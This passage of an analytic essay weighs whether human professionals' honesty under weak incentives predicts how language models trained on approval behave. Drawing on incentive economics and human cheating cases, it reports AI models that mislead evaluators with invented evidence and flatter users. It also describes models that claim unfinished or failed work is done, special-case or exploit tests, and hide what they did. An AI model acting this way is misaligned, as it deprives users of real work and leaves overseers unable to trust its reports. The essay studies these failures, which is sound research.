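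Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help show whether fear of discipline matters. Both groups benefit from better AI, but only lawyers can lose a licence, so if that fear matters, the number of cases involving lawyers should fall faster. The comparison would be imperfect because lawyers can also afford better research tools, though even these make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which leading legal research products gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time.

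Researchers would get better evidence by measuring all failures, including those nobody caught. They could draw court filings at random and check every citation, before and after a court raised its penalties. Software can already do much of this checking. The Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, offers a tool that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. To study medical boards, researchers could compare patients' outcomes in states with strict and lenient boards, or before and after a board changed its policy.

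The military study covered all the patients, not only those who sued, and found that the extra care doctors gave when patients could sue brought no measurable benefit. The rechecks in Gujarat showed that fear of losing their certificates had not kept auditors honest. Both results suggest that a distant threat of punishment does less to keep work sound than its defenders hope, although neither tested what would happen if the threat disappeared.

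Licensing also affects who enters a profession, which may matter more than discipline. A board that revokes few licences still keeps out everyone who has not finished medical school or cannot pass the examinations. Disciplinary records and malpractice claims cannot measure this benefit, because the people kept out never treat a patient. Evidence on doctors' examination scores suggests the benefit is real, since even among doctors who passed, the lowest scorers' patients died somewhat more often.

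## Salaries, weak incentives and professional work

Lawsuits and licensing boards put little pressure on most professionals, because few failures lead to a penalty. Pay often puts little pressure on them too. A teacher on a salary earns the same this month no matter how much her pupils like her or how much they learn. Her school could pay her more for better results, but economists have found good reasons not to. If professionals do good work partly because looking good earns them little extra, their record may not be much evidence of how agents would behave under strong pressure.

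### Why employers pay flat wages

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the fact that most jobs have several parts, some easier to measure than others. A test can measure how well a teacher's pupils spell and do arithmetic, but not how curious they are or how clearly they think. If the school pays the teacher for test scores, she will probably work harder, but she will also move time from the rest of her teaching to what is on the test.

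Whether the bonus is worth paying depends on what the pupils lose. Let B₁ be the value of an extra hour spent on basic skills and B₂ the value of an hour spent on thinking skills, and suppose each extra hour on basic skills takes s hours away from thinking skills. In simplified form, the school should reward test scores only if

B₁ − sB₂ > 0.

If s is one half and an hour on thinking skills is worth three times as much as an hour on basic skills, the result is negative, so the bonus does harm even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

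Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an extreme case. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't measure how much care he takes, and a house built with no care is worthless. The builder doesn't mind working a certain number of hours and will divide them as the owner asks. Even a small bonus for punctuality then gives him a reason to spend all his time on speed, so the owner does best to pay a fixed price. Real builders are less extreme, but such bonuses are rare in home remodelling and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

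Other patterns fit the theory. Newspapers may pay freelance writers by the word but staff reporters a salary. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that franchisees have a reason to look after a business they own, whereas a manager on commission might neglect the restaurant's long-term value. Employers can also use rules instead of rewards, such as forbidding salaried staff to do private business at work.

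Not all professionals work for flat pay, though. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, cite surveys in which 60% of American doctors were self-employed and 85% of those in group practices had pay linked to revenue from patients.

### A model of quality and appeal

Approval can distort work in the same way as a test score. Suppose a consultant can put effort into real quality, q, or into mere appeal, a, such as handsome slides and compliments. Her clients notice quality, but they respond twice as strongly to appeal:

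approval = q + 2a.

She earns b for each unit of approval. She also cares about her work, and each unit of quality gives her satisfaction worth 1, whoever is watching. Her effort costs her (q + a)²/2 + a²/4. The first term means that quality and appeal draw on the same time and energy, and that each extra unit costs more than the last. The second is an extra cost of appeal, perhaps because she finds flattery tiring. She chooses q and a, neither of them below zero, to maximise

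b(q + 2a) + q − (q + a)²/2 − a²/4.

An extra unit of quality brings her b + 1 and costs q + a. An extra unit of appeal brings her 2b and costs q + a + a/2.

If she spends nothing on appeal, she raises quality until its marginal cost equals its marginal benefit, which gives q = 1 + b. Adding appeal would then have a marginal benefit of 2b and a marginal cost of 1 + b, so she does it only if b is greater than 1.

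When b is above 1, she does some of each, and both costs must equal their benefits:

q + a = 1 + b
q + a + a/2 = 2b

Subtracting the first line from the second gives a/2 = b − 1. So a = 2(b − 1) and q = 3 − b, until quality reaches zero at b = 3.

| Reward for approval, b | Quality, q | Appeal, a | Approval, q + 2a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

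Up to b = 1, increasing the reward improves her work, as her employer hopes. Beyond that, each increase lowers quality, and at b = 2 her work is no better than with no reward. But approval rises three times as fast above b = 1 as below it, so an employer who looked only at approval would think the stronger reward was a great success.

### How much depends on the assumptions

If clients respond k times as strongly to appeal as to quality, and she gets satisfaction m from each unit of quality, gaming starts at b = m/(k − 1). This threshold rises if she cares more about her work and falls if her clients are more easily swayed by appeal. If k is 1 or less, she never games, because effort spent on quality wins at least as much approval as the same effort spent on appeal.

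Quality also does not have to fall. If k is 1.5, gaming starts at b = 2, and quality then stays at 3 however strong the reward becomes. If quality and appeal did not compete for the same effort, she would flatter her clients at any level of reward, but her work would still improve as the reward rose.

If k = 2 and she had no interest of her own in the work, she would do no good work at any level of reward, because appeal would always be the easier way to win approval. Similarly, a flat wage works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model only if people will do some work without a bonus.

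For any of these numbers, a strong enough reward will lead her to game whenever winning approval through appeal takes less effort than winning it through quality. The model can't show how strong that reward must be for real people, but in some cases people have measured what happened after someone else raised the stakes.

### Test scores in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began to attach serious consequences to a yearly multiple-choice exam. If fewer than 15% of a school's pupils reached the national norm in reading, the school went on probation and its whole staff risked dismissal or reassignment. Pupils in certain grades had to repeat the year if they scored too low. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched answers from 1993 to 2000 for signs that teachers or administrators had cheated, for example by changing pupils' answers.

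They looked for two signs of cheating. The first was a jump in scores in the year of the cheating and a fall the next, because the pupils had not really learned anything. The second was odd patterns of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of hard questions, or pupils missing easy questions and getting hard ones right.

Suspicious answers and scores that jump and then fall back can each have an innocent cause. In most classrooms the two signs were nearly unrelated, but scores jumped and fell back in a far higher share of the classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used the ordinary classrooms to predict how often both signs would occur together by chance, and counted the excess as cheating.

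By this method, 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms cheated each year, depending on how strictly they defined the signs of cheating. The true figure is probably higher, because when they simulated cheating by correcting six answers for half of a class, the method caught it less than 60% of the time.

In 2002 the school system let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions a few weeks after the exam. In the classes they had judged most likely to have involved cheating, the average reading gain since the previous year fell from 28.8 points on the exam to 12.6 on the retest. The citywide average gain had been 14.3 points. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, averaging 20.6 points on the exam and 21.1 on the retest.

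Cheating rose sharply after 1996 in low-achieving classes, but not in average or better ones. For a class one standard deviation below average, the two policies together roughly doubled the chance of cheating on a given test, from a base of 1.1%. Yet no elementary school on probation lost its staff in those years, and holding pupils back did not directly affect teachers' pay.

This looks something like the threshold in the model, since cheating rose only where teachers had most to fear from low scores. But Jacob and Levitt's method detected no cheating in about 95% of classrooms, and they cite several studies suggesting that such policies can also raise real achievement.

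### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, told investors that it grew by selling existing customers more of the products they needed. In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which ended a criminal investigation in 2020, the bank admitted that its branches worked very differently. By about 2010, many people in the bank thought the sales goals employees had to meet were far too high to reach by selling only products that customers wanted. Managers put extreme pressure on staff to meet them, and many employees believed they could lose their jobs if they fell short.

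Thousands of employees cheated by forging signatures, opening accounts without customers' permission, and moving customers' money into the new accounts so that the accounts would count as sales. Some also changed customers' phone numbers or email addresses, in part to keep the bank's satisfaction surveys from reaching them.

Wells Fargo's own analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* (2016). Only about 85,000 of the deposit accounts, or one in 18, had incurred fees, according to the CFPB's consent order (2016), so most of those customers had no charge to alert them.

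The bank dismissed roughly 5,300 employees, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Assesses Largest Fine in Agency's History* (2016), but its leaders had known about the cheating for years. An internal investigator called it a "growing plague" in 2004. Leaders still raised the goals nearly every year until 2013, and the head of the retail business promoted managers who tolerated the cheating and held them up as models. The bank dropped the goals in 2016.

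Few executives paid large penalties for this. The OCC (2025), which regulates national banks, found that a former Wells Fargo risk executive had failed to credibly challenge the bonus scheme. It later settled her case for $0, down from a $10 million penalty, American Banker reported in *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

We can't infer how often sales goals have this effect from Wells Fargo, because the case is well known for how badly things went wrong. But so many employees took part for so long that it is hard to blame on a few dishonest people.

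### Higher fees for doctors

Doctors responded to stronger incentives without any obvious fraud. In 1997 Medicare merged 210 payment areas into 89, which raised doctors' fees in some places and lowered them in others for reasons that had little to do with local patients. Clemens and Gottlieb found that where fees rose by 2%, doctors provided about 3% more care.

The increase was mostly in elective procedures such as cataract surgery, while cancer procedures and dialysis hardly changed. Clemens and Gottlieb would expect this pattern from doctors who care about their patients as well as their income. A doctor can remove a cataract a little earlier than necessary and still help the patient, but nobody benefits from dialysis they don't need. Among patients with heart disease, the extra care made no clear difference to deaths or heart attacks, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out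 a benefit.

Medicare changed the fees by only a few per cent and paid for services, not for patients' approval. The doctors' concern for their patients seems to have limited what they did for money, but we don't know whether it would still have done so if the reward had been as strong as the pressure at Wells Fargo.

### When strong incentives raise real output

Strong rewards can work very well when an employer can measure the work. In 1994 and 1995 the Safelite Glass Corporation, which replaces car windscreens, moved its workers from hourly wages to piece rates, while guaranteeing them roughly their old wage. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that absenteeism fell and output rose by between 20% and 36%, depending on what he held constant. More than half of the gain in output came from the average worker producing more, and some of the rest came from hiring and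 keeping better workers. The published version puts the rise in output per worker at 44% and reports that profits also increased.

A count of windscreens is hard to game because the firm can easily see how many a worker has fitted, and a customer will soon notice one that leaks. In the model's terms, appeal is worth very little in this job, so a stronger reward mostly produces more real work. Lazear cites similar results for jockeys, who do better when their pay depends on performance, and for Canadian tree planters, who plant more on piece rates but tire faster.

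Lazear expects firms that keep hourly wages to have good reasons, such as the cost of monitoring or better quality, so he doesn't conclude that every firm should pay piece rates. This agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom, who point out that manufacturers who pay piece rates often monitor quality carefully.

### Do rewards displace intrinsic motivation?

In the model, the consultant cares just as much about her work no matter how strongly her employer rewards approval. Some psychologists think that rewards weaken this kind of interest, because people come to see the work as something they do for the money. If a reward of b = 1 halved her satisfaction from good work, she would start to game, and quality would fall from 2 to 0.5, which is lower than it would be with no reward.

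In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments on how rewards affect people's interest in an activity. People who had expected a prize or payment tended to spend less of their free time on the activity afterwards, while people who had received praise spent more. Judy Cameron and David Pierce, however, had concluded in 1994 that rewards reduced interest only under certain conditions. Many of these experiments gave students or children puzzles and games for a short time, so they are weak evidence about someone who has practised medicine for 20 years.

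Lazear writes that his data "unambiguously" refute the claim that paying for output may reduce it. They do refute it for Safelite, but they don't show that the workers stayed interested in the job. He measured output while the reward was in place, whereas the psychologists measured what people chose to do after it ended, so both results can be right. A firm that counts windscreens may not need its workers to enjoy fitting them, but a hospital depends on its doctors' interest in the work wherever it can't measure what they do.

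Payment doesn't seem to completely eliminate concern for patients. The Incidental Economist's *Physicians care about patients and money* describes an experiment in which both the method of payment and the patients' health affected how much care people chose to give.

Rewards probably weaken some people's interest in some tasks, but nobody knows how much this matters in professional work. The case against strong rewards doesn't depend on that effect. A Chicago teacher could have still loved teaching and changed a few test answers to protect her school. Similarly, the consultant starts to game above the threshold even though she cares as much as before.

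### Good work under weak pressure

A researcher who studied the consultant only at b = 0.5 and b = 1 would see quality rise from 1.5 to 2 without any gaming, and might predict a quality of 3 at b = 2 and 4 at b = 3. The true figures are 1 and 0, and the researcher could not have foreseen this drop from the earlier measurements.

The evidence on human professionals has the same weakness, because they did much of their good work when slightly more approval was worth little to them. The Zurich dentists who told a healthy man to leave his tooth alone risked, at most, disappointing one stranger. The telemedicine doctors who refused to prescribe antibiotics could expect only a few more bad ratings a year.

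The temptation to game approval depends on how much a professional gains from a little more of it, rather than on how much of her income depends on it in total. A defender might object that self-employed doctors and lawyers are under strong pressure because their whole income comes from clients, but a doctor with a full waiting room loses almost nothing when one patient leaves unhappy. The Chilean testing stations with a local monopoly were in a similar position, and they became more lenient when a competitor arrived.

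The record of human professionals therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that trained people who care about their work often do it well when extra approval brings them little. It doesn't show how they would behave if the reward were several times stronger, let alone how a language model will behave under the pressure of training. To find out, someone would have to strengthen the reward and measure quality separately, as the Chicago schools did when they retested their pupils.

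## Language models trained on human approval

Chicago's schools retested pupils to find out what had happened to their test scores. Researchers can test a language model more thoroughly, in a way nobody could test a doctor. They can train it to seek approval, give it problems with known answers before and after the training, and ask people who don't know the answers to judge its work.

### Approval without better answers

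Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran such an experiment with two small language models. One answered two-choice questions about passages of several thousand words and argued for its answers. Careful readers with no time limit had already settled the right answers. The other model wrote short programs, each of which counted as correct if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

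The researchers then trained both models on approval. For the questions, they tried two reward models separately. One was based on people's judgements of similar arguments, the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. They had too few judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. This was meant to imitate a busy evaluator, since evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked a program by writing two or three simple tests.

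Finally, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the work came from before or after the training.

| | Questions, judgements of similar arguments | Questions, general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
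| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong work that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. After the models received one kind of training, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of their answers to two-option questions, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

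The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after the training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not being careless. But wrong programs now often passed every test an evaluator wrote, whereas before the training they had typically failed the first one. The programs had also become harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. In the question task, the model had made up evidence for wrong answers even before the training, but some of it was nonsense. After the training, it supported one wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

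When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models answered correctly more often and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The models were therefore capable of improving, but rewarding approval did not make them improve. The models trained on approval resembled the consultant whose quality stays level above a certain reward while her approval keeps rising.

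Evaluators' verdicts on the programs correlated with correctness at 0.49, which is higher than the correlation of about 0.39 between supervisors' ratings and employees' output. Evaluators could tell many good programs from bad ones, but their approval was still too poor a guide to quality to train on.

These were small models, even for 2024, and the evaluators had very little time. With an hour for each program, they would presumably have caught more of the errors. The programming model was also trained on simulated human ratings rather than real ones. The result is good evidence that ordinary training on approval can raise approval without raising quality, but it can't show how often this happens in the much larger models that companies now sell.

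### An update that users liked

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o, then the product's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and encourage their doubts and impulsive plans.

OpenAI said in May 2025 that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

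The company had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. Users also helped end the problem by complaining loudly. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering reply is judging only that reply, and may well object to the same flattery after seeing a stranger get it for a terrible idea.

### Research tasks and mergeable code

Models have become far more capable since then and now do a good deal of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the work of the company's own agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents completed, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of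 four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing tasks better. If agents completed 60% of routine tasks and 10% of awkward ones, raising the share of routine tasks from 26% to 72% would lift the success rate from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, but OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, and a smaller shift could explain some of the improvement.

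Many research tasks also have no answer key, so someone usually has to judge whether an agent has succeeded, which makes approval the measure again, though at least these judges are experts. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had said in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

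The Rundown AI also describes an assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, by the independent AI evaluator METR. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, but its findings do not depend on whether researchers liked the help. Anthropic's own index indicates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, but the index relies partly on ratings by Claude.

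Programming offers a better measure. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that testing whether AI-written code is correct is no longer enough, because code can work and still be badly written. They asked more than 20 experienced developers to build tasks from open-source projects the developers maintain, and to set the criteria for merging a change (accepting it into the project). A developer spent over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse any change that failed one.

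Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, gives these scores among others:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
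| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic gave a score of 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores 0, and one that passes them all gets credit for how many of the other criteria it meets, so a score is not quite the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Since no solution can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must have passed every blocking criterion. Maintainers' standards are still expert opinion, but the developers set them out for each task in advance, so a model can't raise its score by describing its work in flattering terms.

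Some of the criteria check for faults that an ordinary user would miss. For example, a user might report a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the program. Repairing only the reported bug will satisfy a user who just retries what failed before, but FrontierCode's criteria require the model to find and repair both. The four models were within 11 points of one another on the older version and are 28 points apart on the stricter one, though the tasks also got larger, so thoroughness can't explain the whole difference.

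Models trained partly on approval can therefore do work that experts would accept by standards set in advance. This supports the weak reading of the argument from professionals but not the strong one, because the same models also learned from tests and other objective checks.

### Proofs and the programs that check them

The most impressive work by AI in 2026 has been in mathematics, and much of it comes with formal proofs. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check. The checking program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before, so it will reject a proof with a gap, even one convincing enough that a rater might approve it.

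The difference matters even to expert readers. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results on 6 October, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day the company revised fourteen manuscripts. It withdrew three others because a sign error, which a proof checker would have caught, had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

Formal proofs are excellent evidence of what models can do, but they provide little evidence about approval, because no rater decides whether a proof passes. A model that proves a hard theorem for a checker may still give a vague and flattering answer to someone who asks whether her business plan makes sense, because the plan has no checker and she may prefer that answer.

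A similar caution applies to research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, but points out that researchers often can't tell right away whether an idea is working. In its test of such work, agents received the main questions of two unpublished papers and thousands of dollars' worth of computing credit, but fell short. The sample is small and agents are improving quickly, but the test resembles the work people hire professionals to do more closely than proving a theorem does.

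### Overselling unfinished work

In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a less flattering account of working with AI in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often for large tasks that were hard to check. The models tended to skip the difficult parts, and they often stopped early but reported that they had finished, with long lists of what they had done and sometimes a row of checkmarks.

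In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a new way of handling several jobs at once. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it replied that it had not.

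In another, a model ran a script to set up some new computers, and the script printed error messages and failed. The model reported that the job was done, and Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. He saw models cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very difficult task.

He tried using a second AI to review the work. This helped, but the first model's description of its work often misled the reviewer. The reviewer's assessment of a project could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because attempts that involved cheating achieved less but looked better.

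Greenblatt writes that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest". He adds that the comparison has limits, because traits that go together in people may not go together in AI systems. A colleague who oversold every report would probably lie about other things too, but the models usually admitted the truth when he asked them directly, and he saw no lie that was both clear and obviously intentional. The comparison still poses a problem for the argument from professionals, which assumes that such colleagues are rare.

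This is one person's experience, and he says his way of working makes these problems more common and easier to notice. Someone working closely with a model on ordinary programming would probably see fewer of them. He suspects the cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade, where a model could earn a reward for work that only looked complete.

### Impossible coding tasks

Developers test for cheating by giving models tasks that they cannot complete honestly. For instance, a test might require a program that adds two numbers correctly and also returns 5 for 2 + 2. A model can report that the test is wrong, or it can write a program with a special case for 2 + 2. Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, the reports that come with new models. *Reward Hacking* summarises some of these results, and the card for Opus 4.7 gives later ones.

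| Model | Cheated, no special instruction | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, so Anthropic probably gave each model about 40 attempts. The difference between 45% and 37.5% would then be only three attempts, which could easily be due to chance. The improvement from 37.5% for Opus 4.6 to 12.5% for Opus 4.7, when the models were told not to cheat, is more convincing.

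A model that cheats on a test is gaming a checker rather than a person, but false reports are closer to seeking approval, since they work only if somebody believes them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, did worse on other measures. According to OpenAI, it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. The Decoder reports that METR tested the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that it cheated at a higher rate than any other publicly tested model. It exploited bugs in the test software, extracted answers it was not meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done.

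METR was trying to estimate the longest tasks the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a person would need. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, so METR did not consider any of the figures reliable. An employer who accepted the work without checking for cheating could have overestimated the length of these tasks more than twentyfold.

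Such behaviour is much rarer in ordinary use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports OpenAI's finding that, in about 0.25% of real coding tasks by its employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. An employee who gave it 20 tasks a day would see this about once a month. That rate may be tolerable for a program that someone will test, but it is high for invented research results.

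### How much the failures count

A defender of the argument from professionals can reply that the failures mostly occur in difficult tasks that are hard to check, that they may result from limited ability, and that they may be going away.

Greenblatt's account supports the claim about hard tasks, and the low rate in OpenAI's everyday work is consistent with it. But this helps the defender less than it seems to, because when a user can easily test a program, the test keeps the work sound and approval adds little. Approval is the only safeguard when nobody can easily tell good work from bad, and the overselling was worst there. Training may even shift errors to places where reviewers miss them.

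Lapses of ability explain some of the failures. A model may lose track of a long task and sincerely report that it has finished, much as a tired employee might. Greenblatt says he often can't tell a lapse from something worse. But his models often recognised an omission as soon as he asked about it, so they could have reported it earlier. Opus 4.7 cheated on 45% of the impossible tasks when given no special instructions and on 12.5% when told not to cheat. Its ability was the same both times, so most of the cheating was avoidable.

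It is harder to judge whether the failures are going away. In April, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and a 45% chance that they would be almost entirely gone. He was referring to tasks as hard for the new models as his own tasks were for the old ones. He thought similar problems would very likely persist in work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it.

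The figures are mixed. Opus 4.7 obeyed an instruction not to cheat much more often than Opus 4.6, but when neither model was given that instruction, they cheated equally often. GPT-5.5 made more false claims of completion than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 overstepped users' wishes more than GPT-5.5. None of these figures covers the GPT-6 models or the newest versions of Claude, which may be better. In August, METR concluded that agents in one OpenAI evaluation had broken its rules mainly to learn how it was scored. OpenAI's researchers were still complaining about slop in November, though some may have meant careless writing rather than false reports.

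A fixed set of impossible tasks also can't settle Greenblatt's forecast, because better models will receive harder work. A developer could eliminate cheating on last year's problems while its models still cheat on week-long projects that customers have no time to check. To score the forecast fairly, someone would have to give the newest models projects at the edge of their ability, compare the models' reports with the work they did, and do the same with the models of April 2027, when the forecast comes due.

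## How strongly people and training processes pursue approval

Language models seem to oversell unfinished work more often than most human colleagues do. One possible reason is that training pushes a model towards approval much harder than a career pushes a person. The two pressures have no common scale, but we can roughly compare how many evaluations a model and a person receive, how noisy those evaluations are and how much each one changes behaviour.

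### Evaluations in a career

An employee appraised once a year gets about 40 appraisals in a working life. A telemedicine doctor who gets 120 star ratings a year, about the typical number in the antibiotics study, would get 4,200 in 35 years. Informal approval is far more frequent. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 220 days a year, has about 154,000 consultations over those 35 years, and most patients show in some way whether they are pleased.

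It is hard to learn much from these signals. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, so an appraisal depends heavily on who gives it. A single star rating also provides little information. In the telemedicine study, the share of five-star ratings was only about five percentage points higher with an antibiotic than with no prescription. A doctor who gave antibiotics to half of her patients and nothing to the rest would need about 260 ratings to distinguish a gap of that size from chance, using the common threshold of two standard errors. Collecting that many ratings would take her more than two years.

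Even a doctor who notices the gap may not act on it. The telemedicine doctors usually withheld antibiotics, but some clinicians in the European cough study seem to have given in to what they thought patients wanted.

### Graded outputs in a training run

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a language model in eight stages. In the last stage, a reward model scored the model's answers to open-ended prompts. Each batch contained five answers to each of 768 prompts, or 3,840 answers, and the team kept the version from iteration 29. If each iteration used one batch, the reward model had scored about 111,000 answers by then.

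That is fewer than the doctor's 154,000 consultations, so the number of evaluations alone does not make training the stronger pressure. But some training runs are much longer. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 outputs each, about 5.3 million in total, though a program graded those by checking the answers.

The bigger difference is in what happens after each grade. A doctor can't find out how the same patient would have rated a different answer, but training makes exactly this comparison. Both recipes use a method called GRPO, which samples several answers to one prompt and, in its standard form, gives each answer the value

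advantage = (score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation.

The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. If five answers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their advantages are −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. Scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03, 3.04 and 3.05 give the same five advantages, so a trivial difference in approval can change the model as much as a large one. Chang and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation when they trained their model to search the web, because the division amplified noise in the grader's scores.

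A large batch also averages out noise. Suppose half of the 3,840 answers had some feature that pleased graders as much as antibiotics pleased the telemedicine patients. The gap in average rating between answers with and without the feature would be more than seven times its standard error, so training could pick up in one batch a preference that a doctor would need years to notice.

Each adjustment is small, but it changes parameters that the model uses for many other answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined two models that had learned to exploit flaws in their rewards. After that training, their behaviour across several kinds of task depended more on what they believed the grader would reward. This is evidence that grading can change a model's general disposition, though ordinary training on approval may have a weaker effect.

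### Choosing the best of many outputs

Strong pressure to win approval need not hurt quality. In the case most favourable to approval, approval equals quality plus appeal, and quality and appeal are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a developer samples several outputs and keeps the one with the highest approval. With 16 samples, the chosen output's approval is on average 2.50 higher than a random output's, and its quality is 1.25 higher. With 1,000 samples, the gains are 4.58 and 2.29.

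The gain divides equally because quality and appeal vary equally. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. For bell curves like these, quality's share of the gain is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(appeal)).

If appeal had a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the gain in approval would come from quality. The most approved of 1,000 would then be 10.25 above average in approval and 1.03 above average in quality. Under these assumptions, selecting harder on approval always improves the work, though less than selecting on quality itself, which would raise quality by 3.24.

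### When appeal wins

This result depends on the bell curve, where extreme values are very rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Heights have light tails, so if two strangers' heights add up to 4.2 metres, both are probably tall. Fortunes have heavy tails, so if two strangers' fortunes add up to ten billion dollars, one of them is probably very rich and the other is not.

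Suppose quality still follows the bell curve, but the chance that an output's appeal exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1, so one output in 100 has an appeal above 10 and one in 10,000 has an appeal above 100. Choosing the best of 16 outputs by approval now raises quality by about 0.7. Choosing the best of 1,000 raises approval by more than 50 but quality by less than 0.1, because the winner is usually an output with extreme appeal and ordinary quality.

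Increasing appeal can also lower quality, as it did for the consultant once her reward passed the threshold. Suppose each extra unit of quality lowers appeal by 1.5 units on average, perhaps because accurate answers contain more caveats. Suppose also that appeal varies for other reasons, with a variance of 1.75. Approval then rises exactly as much as in the favourable case, but quality falls.

| Appeal | Change in quality, best of 16 | Change in quality, best of 1,000 |
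|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, independent of quality | +1.25 | +2.29 |
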